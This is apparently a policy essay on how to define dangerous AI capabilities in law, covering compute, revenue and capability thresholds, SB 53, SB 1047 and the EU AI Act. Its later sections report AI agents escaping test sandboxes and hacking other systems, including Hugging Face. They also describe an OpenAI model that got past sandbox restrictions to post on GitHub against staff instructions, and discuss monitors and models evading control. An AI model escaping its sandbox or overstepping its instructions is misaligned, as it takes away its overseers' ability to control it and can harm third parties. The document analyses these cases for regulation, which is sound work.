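# How to define dangerous AI capabilities so that they can be measured and upheld in law

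## What a dangerous capability definition is and what it has to do

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to severe harm if someone misuses the model or nobody controls it. Examples include helping a novice make a biological weapon and breaking into computer networks without a human operator. Some laws, and the published policies of the leading AI companies, require a developer to guard a model more closely, report on it or hold it back once it has such a capability. A dangerous capability definition is the wording that determines when those duties begin.

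The models in question are foundation models, which California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, defines as models with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their day. SB 53 identifies them by training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, and sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, uses a threshold that moves as the best models improve. It counts as frontier any general-purpose model or system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks or questions with a scoring method, used to compare models.

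Many of the capabilities that worry drafters belong to AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent is usually a model plus software that lets the model run programs, browse the web or hand work to other agents.

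A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. It lists capability thresholds, which are the levels of a capability at which a duty or safeguard begins to apply, and states what the developer will do at each. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen developers agreed to adopt them. SB 53 now requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish one. The thresholds are still largely qualitative, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out.

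### The parts of a definition

A usable definition has five parts: what is being defined, the level that matters, the test for that level, who decides whether it has been reached, and what happens if it has. A speed limit has all five, so drivers rarely argue about what it means. Texts that define dangerous AI capabilities often have only two or three.

An early version of SB 53 makes a good specimen, because it contained an express definition of "dangerous capability". According to the July 2025 bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), the term meant the capacity of a foundation model to do any of four things:

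- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct or assist in a cyberattack;
- engage, with limited human intervention, in conduct that would be extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

| Part | A 65 mph speed limit | The July 2025 draft of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
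| Thing defined | The speed of a car | A model's capacity to do any of the four things |
| Level | Above 65 mph | "Expert-level" for weapons, "limited human intervention" for crimes, none for cyberattacks |
| Test | A radar gun | None; each developer describes its own |
| Decider | A police officer, then a court | The developer, then a court if the Attorney General sues |
| Consequence | A fine | The developer must publish how it assesses and reduces the resulting "catastrophic risk" |

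If a cell is empty or vague, someone has to fill it in later. The cyberattack item, for example, specifies no level. A model that corrects the spelling in a fraudulent email has arguably assisted in a cyberattack, and on that reading almost every language model had a dangerous capability years ago.

Before passing the bill, the legislature folded the separate term "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk", according to a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted clause covers a cyberattack only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The July wording covered a model that helps a human hacker at every step, but the enacted cyberattack clause does not. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for people who draft AI legislation, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026)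 warn that changing a few words can substantially alter a law's reach, as it did here.

The enacted law also lets companies choose the level and the test, though a large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

### Two demands

A definition is measurable if two competent testers, working separately on the same model, would reach the same answer. Many current thresholds do not meet this standard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and finds that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. The companies also measure different things. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much extra harm to expect, while OpenAI's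 depends on what the model can do, so a model can cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. A number alone does not make a threshold measurable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes Anthropic's threshold for AI research as quantitative and fairly precise, but criticizes the company for not indicating how it would measure it.

Unless a definition states the test conditions, two testers can run the same test on the same model, reach different conclusions and both be right. What a model achieves depends on how hard the tester works to bring out its best performance, which is called elicitation. The tester can write better prompts, supply tools such as a code editor, allow more attempts, pay for more computing time or train the model further on similar tasks. A tester who gives the model one attempt and no tools may report that it cannot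 do a job, while another with a week and a larger budget may get it to finish. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by defining capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

Most tests measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what the law is meant to address. Nobody can run a trial of whether a model would help a terrorist release a pathogen, so testers might score its answers to laboratory questions instead. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a chain of proxies in which training compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, and developers can estimate it before training starts. Capability is much harder to measure and generally can't be measured until the model exists. Risk is harder still.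 A drafter can therefore nearly always increase agreement between testers by choosing a proxy further from the harm, but the testers may then agree about the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues report that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world.

A definition must also hold up in law, meaning that the people it binds can know their duties and a court would enforce it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* predicts that if companies cannot tell whether a model falls within the law, some will waste effort doing more than it requires, others will break it without meaning to, and the public will be left with weaker compliance and more litigation. If a duty begins before training, a developer cannot use a capability test to find out whether it applies, because there is no model to test yet.

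A definition can be enforceable in law without being measurable, or the reverse. Courts enforce "reasonable care" every day, although no instrument measures it. A company's secret benchmark might give the same score on every run, but a competitor could not tell from that score what the law required. One provision of SB 53 calls for something close to both. It requires California's Department of Technology to review each year which models and developers the law covers, and to aim for definitions that developers can apply before training or deployment, that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports broader criteria from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who wants a legal definition to be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, and to cover neither too much nor too little. The review calls such criteria contested and probably incomplete,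 and adds that a drafter may have to trade one against another.

### Rules, standards and open texture

*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses a 65 mph speed limit to illustrate a rule, which attaches a definite legal result to a triggering fact. Under a standard such as "drive carefully", a judge or jury decides only afterwards what "carefully" required, by considering whether the driver took enough care given the fog, the traffic and the state of the tyres.

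The choice between rules and standards is partly a choice about who does the work. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, observed that rules typically take more work to create, while standards take more work for people to interpret and for courts to apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it means for them. Kaplow treated this distinction as separate from how detailed a law is, and people drafting AI laws need to do the same. Much of the numbered list of four items in the July draft of SB 53 was a standard, although it looked as exact as a rule, because the meaning of "assist" and "limited" would have been settled only when someone applied them to a model.

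Even a plain rule can leave it unclear what its nouns cover. The classic example comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers automobiles, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that general words have "a core of settled meaning" and around it a "penumbra of debatable cases", where someone has to take responsibility for a decision that the word does not determine. Lawyers call this property open texture, meaning that nobody can settle in advance how a general word applies to cases nobody foresaw.

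The American jurist Lon Fuller argued that even core cases can be in doubt. As Schauer (2008) recounts, Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary use of the word, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. The programmer David Turner turned Hart's rule into an online game that gives players the rule, some instructions for interpreting it and a short set of questions. Luu uses the game in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* to show that people disagree even when they have those instructions.

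Hart remarked that people keep inventing variants that fit existing words badly. A new kind of vehicle appears in parks every few years. AI developers release new kinds of system much faster, and "agent", "autonomous" and "research" are vaguer than "vehicle".

### Why exact words invite gaming and loose words invite dispute

Exact wording is the obvious remedy for open texture, but it has a poor record where the people bound by the text have a strong reason to get round it. In the late 1960s, the Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", with the aim of keeping them out of space. The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* pairs this example with one in which an exact definition failed without anyone trying to evade it. In the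 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

If a threshold is set in training compute, a developer can stop training just below it, and better algorithms will in any case produce equally capable models with less compute. If the threshold is a test score, a developer can put little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities and report a low score. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

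Loose wording is harder to evade, since a judge can always ask what the drafters were trying to prevent, but honest people read it differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". A company's lawyer and a government official could disagree in good faith about what counts as "high", and no measurement would settle it. American manufacturers once went to court over whether a three-horsepower electric motor can be a "small" one, even though a motor's power can be measured in an agreed unit. Until a court rules, whoever interprets the wording first has the advantage, and under a company's own framework that is the company. Anterola and colleagues worry that when thresholds are hard to compare or audit, a developer can defend almost any release schedule while claiming to keep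 much the same promises as its competitors.

The 2023 order paired its broad description with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which would apply until the Department of Commerce wrote more detailed technical conditions.

### A sentence to improve

The chapters that follow keep returning to one phrase, a first attempt at a definition:

> a model able to automate AI research

The capability matters because it has no single victim or weapon attached to it. Anterola and colleagues treat it separately from cyberattacks and biological weapons for that reason: AI systems that do the work of AI researchers could worsen many other dangers, among them loss of control over AI and the concentration of power. It is also hard to define. Of the five parts, the phrase supplies only the thing defined, and that loosely. It leaves these questions open:

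- How much of the research? The work runs from choosing a question, through writing code and running experiments, to judging what the results mean. A model might write all the code and choose none of the questions.
- At what cost? If a model needs $10,000 of computing to replace a day's work that costs $1,000, it can automate the job, but no laboratory has much reason to let it.
- With what help? A model may succeed only when a person splits the project into pieces, checks each one and restarts the model when it goes astray. Tools and elicitation raise the same question.
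- Compared with what? The yardstick could be a new recruit, the best scientist in the field or a whole laboratory. Anthropic at one time chose an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anterola and colleagues would instead ask whether AI progress has broken away from its earlier trend.
- Judged by whom? The developer has the model, the test results and the records of how its own staff work. A regulator may have none of them, and the developer is the one that bears the cost if the answer is yes.

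## Choosing what to define: computing power, capability, harm or company

The phrase "a model able to automate AI research" defines a model by its capability. A drafter could instead define it by the computing power used to make it, the harm it might do, how unfamiliar it is, how many people use it, or the company that built it. The choice matters most for duties that begin before training.

| Object of the definition | What a developer knows before training | What emerges only later | Usual failure | Example |
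|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A good estimate of the total | The exact total, with any further training | Better methods reach the same capability with less | 10^26 operations in SB 53 |
| Capability | A forecast from earlier models | Test results | Testers disagree or miss what the model can do | "High-impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act |
| Risk or harm | An educated guess | Whether anyone got hurt | The proof comes too late | "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 |
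| Novelty | Whether the plan goes beyond existing models | What the model does that nobody expected | Nobody has a measure of the unexpected | US law on new chemicals |
| Number of users | Nothing firm | A count, after release | A model used only inside a company has no outside users | Annex XIII of the EU AI Act |
| Company | Last year's revenue | This year's revenue | A small company can build a strong model | $500 million in SB 53 |

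### Computing power

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations. That would fall just under the 10^26 threshold in both SB 53 and Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

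According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models in 2024 had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so any model above the order's threshold of 10^26 would have used at least twice as much compute as its predecessors. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a specialized model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

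A developer can't stay under SB 53's computing power threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. The law counts the computing power used in the first stage, on raw text, and in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages that adapt a model to particular tasks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

In December 2026 it became clear that computing power had become a poor proxy for capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many had used "considerably less", according to a passage that the pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026) quotes in *backslashN's Shortform*. The same post links to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so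 these models stay below the threshold even under SB 53's wider count. A reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it.

Those exceptions matter under SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold, so one such model would keep Anthropic covered by the law. But the duty to publish a transparency report on release applies only to frontier models, which are those above the threshold. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations doesn't trigger that duty, even if it outperforms every frontier model.

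The drift was predictable. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the historical doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 2^(38/16), or roughly five, over the 38 months between the Biden order and Kaplan's post. A capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 2 × 10^25 by December 2026. That would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only for about another 16 months. A fixed threshold also keeps catching older, less efficient models whose capabilities are no longer exceptional.

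The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns in commentary on threshold design that two other techniques weaken the link between training compute and capability. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The other is inference scaling, which lets a finished model do more computation on each problem, none of which counts as training. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

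Kaplan's post also weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. A regulator relying on them would have put some models on the wrong side of the threshold, and would have needed the developer's own records to correct the mistake.

### How SB 1047 went from "or" to "and"

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went through two definitions of a "covered model". Both used a threshold of 10^26 operations but combined it with different criteria.

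The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The drafters included this alternative test to keep the law from going out of date as training became more efficient.

After companies and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the state Assembly removed the capability test and added a cost floor. A model now had to both use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. (The final version also covered expensive modifications of covered models, with their own compute and cost thresholds.) The change had no immediate effect, because 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. But once a dollar bought more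 than 10^18 operations, some models above the compute threshold would cost too little to be covered.

Three hypothetical models show the difference:

| Model | May 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $150 million | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $40 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^25 operations, $20 million, performs like a 2024 model trained with over 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |

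The third row describes the kind of model that Kaplan's post suggests is now common, and only the abandoned test would have caught it.

That test had its own problems. If the best models of 2024 had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, the comparison model did not exist when the Senate voted, and testers would have had to estimate its performance. The baseline was also fixed at 2024, so as the field improved, the test would have covered cheap, ordinary models as well as dangerous ones, which is roughly what the bill's opponents feared.

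### Capability

A definition based on capability avoids the compute problem because it applies however the developer achieved the capability. The Biden order's broad description worked this way, and it also covered models that someone could easily modify to perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. A model counted even if the developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing the dangerous capability. This is sensible because safeguards can fail, and thieves can remove them from a stolen model.

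The EU AI Act uses a relative test instead. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Training compute above 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A later chapter discusses this presumption.

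A relative test never goes out of date, but it has the opposite flaw to SB 1047's fixed baseline. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and ten better models exist two years later, the old model may no longer match the most advanced ones, although its instructions still work just as well. Article 3(64) also does not specify how many models count as "the most advanced". If only the leader counts, the second-best model is not covered.

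For a specific danger, a drafter needs to set an absolute threshold for the dangerous capability itself. A relative test is better suited to deciding which models to examine closely.

Capability tests can't be run until a model has been trained. To partly address this, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers can check this number during training, and Kaplan agrees that it helps to forecast how strong the finished model will be, but objects to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push companies to do more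 reinforcement learning instead.

### Risk and harm

Legislators ultimately care about harm, and SB 53 defines it numerically. The law describes a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic used the same figures in a draft federal bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of harm on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

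The figures describe an event that has not happened, so testing a model cannot measure them directly. Someone has to estimate how likely an attack is, how much the model would help and how many people would be exposed. The word "imminent" makes the definition even harder to meet. A model that could help to make a weapon next year, if the wrong person obtained it, may pose a grave risk that no official can call imminent.

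A harm threshold can miss incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

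The text of the law makes that result unsurprising. Three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside all four, even though it demonstrates a capability the law exists to address. The following month, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it.

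### Banning a system by its outcome

Some campaigners want to go further and ban any AI system that could cause human extinction. Lawyers object that nobody could apply such a ban in time. A developer needs to know on the day training starts whether the project is legal, and a prosecutor needs to be able to prove in court that it is not. Only the catastrophe would provide conclusive proof, and until then each side would call experts who disagree. A developer who sincerely believed the system was safe would go ahead, so the ban would mainly bind people who already agreed with it.

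Arms control avoids having to define catastrophe by restricting things that inspectors can weigh and measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for nuclear material using a threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that a bomb could be made. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export control arrangement, is strictest about rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. By analogy, a law on AI would ban or control precursors to catastrophe, such as a model's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running there.

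A precursor can be measurable and still be the wrong one to define. The 1994 US ban on "assault weapons" listed particular models and features, and limited magazines to ten rounds. Manufacturers and gun owners knew what it covered, but many hunting rifles at least as powerful as the banned guns stayed legal. Critics say many of the listed features affected a gun's appearance more than how many people it could kill. A precursor needs evidence linking it to the harm, and that evidence is weaker for AI than it was for plutonium.

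The lawyers' objection also has less force once harm has occurred, because a court awarding damages doesn't have to predict it. A definition based on harm therefore works well in the SAFE AI Act, one of three federal proposals discussed below, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A drafter can also state that the law's purpose is to prevent the catastrophe, which helps a judge interpret the technical terms.

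### Novelty and number of users

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses defining frontier models by how little anyone knows about them, an option that legislators have barely tried. US chemicals law works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and anyone who wants to make a substance that is not on the list has to notify the agency first. Under a similar AI law, a model would leave the regulated category once officials understood it well enough, without anyone having to revise a numerical threshold.

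An official can check whether a chemical is new by looking up its formula in a list, but no list could settle whether a model is new, because one version may differ from the last by a week of extra training. A regulator would have to decide case by case or fall back on a proxy such as compute. A familiar model can also be dangerous, even if officials already understand that it can write malicious software. Novelty is therefore a reason to examine a model, but regulators would have poor grounds to stop examining one just because it is no longer new.

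Users are easier to count. Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the Commission weighs the number of users among several criteria, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has reached 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Counting users suits harms that grow with the audience, such as bad medical advice, but is of very little use for assessing the risk of biological weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

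### The company

SB 53 applies most of its duties only to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. Illinois's SB 315 will also require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

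There is a good case for basing the definition mainly on the company. Its revenue is in the accounts before training starts and doesn't change when someone invents a better algorithm. Many dangers also depend on how the company guards its models against theft, how it isolates its tests, and whether staff can stop a release. These practices apply to every model it builds, including those under the compute threshold. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The accusation is about the company's conduct, so it would make sense whatever the models had scored on a benchmark.

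A revenue threshold can miss developers of very strong models. A start-up with rich investors and no product can train such a model while earning nothing, and a fast-growing company may escape the duties for a year because the law looks at the previous year's revenue. A definition based on revenue alone would also cover supermarkets and banks. For now, LawAI prefers compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer.

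Like the final version of SB 1047, SB 53 combines two thresholds. Most of its requirements apply only if both the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue are high enough, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. A model can therefore fall outside these requirements because its developer earns too little or because efficient training kept its computing power below the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the policies should cover among the choices California still has to make as it puts the law into practice.

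To exempt small firms but still cover efficient models, a law could require any company that spends heavily on AI development to test all its strongest models, regardless of how much compute they used. The test results would then determine which safeguards apply. Spending would be a better threshold than revenue because it would also cover start-ups with no sales, but a regulator would need access to the company's books.

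### What the federal proposals leave to a regulator

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Officials would have to decide much of what counts as "dangerous" after the law passed.

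| Bill | What triggers or shapes the duties | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The size of the developer, in the July 2026 version | Evaluation, to independent organizations; it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The release of an advanced model, which needs approval | Evaluation, to independent organizations; approval, to the government |
| SAFE AI Act | The use of a model inside or outside the company | Safety standards and testing, to the government |

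The FRONTIER Act entry is based on Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), which describes reporting and audit duties tiered by developer size. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

The SAFE AI Act would also regulate the speed of AI progress, which no earlier law has done. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The Center could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

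To limit growth in capability, and not just capability itself, someone also has to choose a score, the period over which to measure it, and which models count. If only released models count, a company can make rapid progress internally and release the results in small steps. If the score comes from a few benchmarks, it may stop rising once models reach the top of the scale, even though their abilities keep growing. Because of the reference to inputs, the Center could limit compute instead, but Kaplan's figures show how much progress can come from better methods with a fixed amount of compute.

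### Models that never leave the company

A laboratory that builds a model able to automate AI research will probably use it first, possibly for months before selling it to anyone. A law that applies only after a model is released would not cover that period.

SB 53 partly covers the internal use of AI models. A large developer's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company (Inside Global Tech, *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation*, 2025). The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. "Extensively" has no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether fifty researchers running a new model for a week would count. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators test models before any internal deployment.

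Whether the EU's AI Act covers testing before a model's release is disputed. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other systems, some lawyers argued that the Act did not cover such testing because of this exemption, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The wording supports them, since a test of an unreleased model clearly takes place before the model is on the market.

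The Act's text also supports the view that some duties apply before release. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The reference to development would add little if everything before release were exempt. Article 2(8) also says that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which doesn't fit well with an agent breaking out of a closed test and into another company's computers.

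Internal use after testing is a separate question. Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if nobody's rights are affected. A model that writes the code for the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product, but its use is also arguably still research. A drafter can avoid this ambiguity by making the duty apply from the first time a company uses a model internally for real work, and by stating that a research exemption ends if the model gains access to systems outside the test.

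## Wording autonomy and long-horizon planning

Laws and safety frameworks use the word "autonomy" for at least five properties. A system may act without a person's approval, run for a long time, complete tasks that would take an expert long, keep pursuing a goal when something blocks it, or sustain and copy itself. Familiar machines show how easily these come apart:

| Property | Something that has it | What it lacks |
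|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval | A spam filter | It never does a job that would take an expert more than a few seconds |
| Runs for a long time | A program that checks every minute, for years, whether a website is up | It can't do anything about a fault except send an alert |
| Completes tasks that take experts long | A model that writes a week's worth of code in an hour while an engineer approves each file | It neither runs for long nor acts without approval |
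| Pursues a goal through obstacles | A robot vacuum cleaner that works its way round the furniture | It can't do expert work |
| Sustains or copies itself | A computer worm | It can't do anything its author didn't program |

AI models also vary in persistence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models reached the limits of a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often looked for a way out, and in one case found one within an hour, so a model can be persistent even in a short run.

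OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split its older "Model Autonomy" category into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI made only self-improvement a "tracked" category, with thresholds and required safeguards, because it thought its accounts of how the other two could cause harm were not yet developed enough.

A drafter also has to choose between describing an ability, a tendency and a way of using the system. An ability is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to, a tendency is what it is inclined to do, and use includes the access and supervision people give it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has a separate list for each. It puts "capabilities to operate autonomously" on the list of abilities and "degree of model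 autonomy" on the list about use, as an example of the level of human oversight. A model that can run a company's accounts alone has the ability even while an accountant approves every payment. Removing that approval would increase its degree of autonomy in use without changing its ability.

### A low bar and a scale without marks

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", among other conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this condition as requiring very little autonomy. A system that needs a person to type in every input still meets it, provided that nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. Only systems that work solely under full manual control fail. The guidelines aren't binding, but their interpretation suits a definition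 that has to cover spam filters as well as agents. The definition excludes ordinary software mainly through another condition, that the system "infers" how to produce its outputs.

Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for deciding that a model poses systemic risk. Point (e), in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, includes the model's "level of autonomy". This must mean more than the low bar, because practically every general-purpose model acts with some independence and would meet it. But the Annex provides no scale for measuring a higher level. The phrase comes under "benchmarks and evaluations", which suggests an ability that someone can test. Yet the same point mentions the tools a model has access to, which depend on how people use it.

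The gap matters because the European Commission advises in its FAQ on the Act that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating a model. A company contesting such a designation could reasonably ask which scale the Commission used.

### Meaningful human oversight

SB 53 includes "level of autonomy" in its definition of an AI model, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not use the word. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one way such a risk can arise is for a model to carry out a cyberattack or commit certain crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This condition depends on how people were using the model at the time, so a weak model running unattended can meet it when a much stronger, closely watched model does not.

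Because the phrase begins with "no", any one of the three kinds of human involvement takes the conduct outside the clause. Suppose a thief tells an agent to empty bank accounts and watches each transfer on a screen without intervening. The thief is overseeing the theft, so on a literal reading the clause doesn't apply. The clause probably does apply if the thief gives the instruction and goes to bed.

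The word "meaningful" is meant to stop a developer from relying on a nominal supervisor. An employee who approves 600 actions an hour has six seconds for each. A court would probably ask what the employee could see and understand, and whether they had enough time and authority to stop the model. Logs and staffing records could provide most of that evidence.

Approving actions one at a time may not be enough, even when the reviewer has plenty of time. OpenAI found that its long-running model could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Its response included a software monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session and alert the user. It is unclear whether such a monitor would count as human oversight under SB 53. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets similar words in the EU Act broadly, accepting that human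 involvement can be indirect, through automated controls that let people supervise a system. A drafter who borrows California's phrase should specify whether an automated alert counts and how soon a person must respond to it.

### Evading control and losing control

SB 53 also lists a behavior of the model, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", as a route to catastrophic risk. The EU Code instead focuses on what people can do, describing the risk of loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

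An incident at OpenAI shows the difference between a model evading control and people losing control of it. A long-running model was working on a public programming contest, and staff told it to post its results only on an internal messaging channel. The contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model got past the sandbox restrictions and posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the posting and, after this and similar incidents, paused access to the model. The model had arguably evaded its developer's control, but people could still shut it down. People could also lose some control over a model that had never evaded anything, for example if a hospital network depended on it so heavily that nobody could safely turn it off.

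"Evading" also leaves open whether intent is required. The model in the contest was following a written instruction, though the wrong one. If evasion requires an intent to escape supervision, someone has to prove what the model was trying to do. If getting past a barrier is enough, the definition will also cover confused models and software bugs, but investigators can settle the matter by checking the logs. I expect most regulators to prefer the second reading for that reason.

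The words "or user" also complicate the clause. If a user talks a model into ignoring its developer's safety rules, the model follows the user's instructions but evades the developer's control. Read literally, the clause covers this common kind of misuse, although SB 53 still requires a risk of catastrophic harm.

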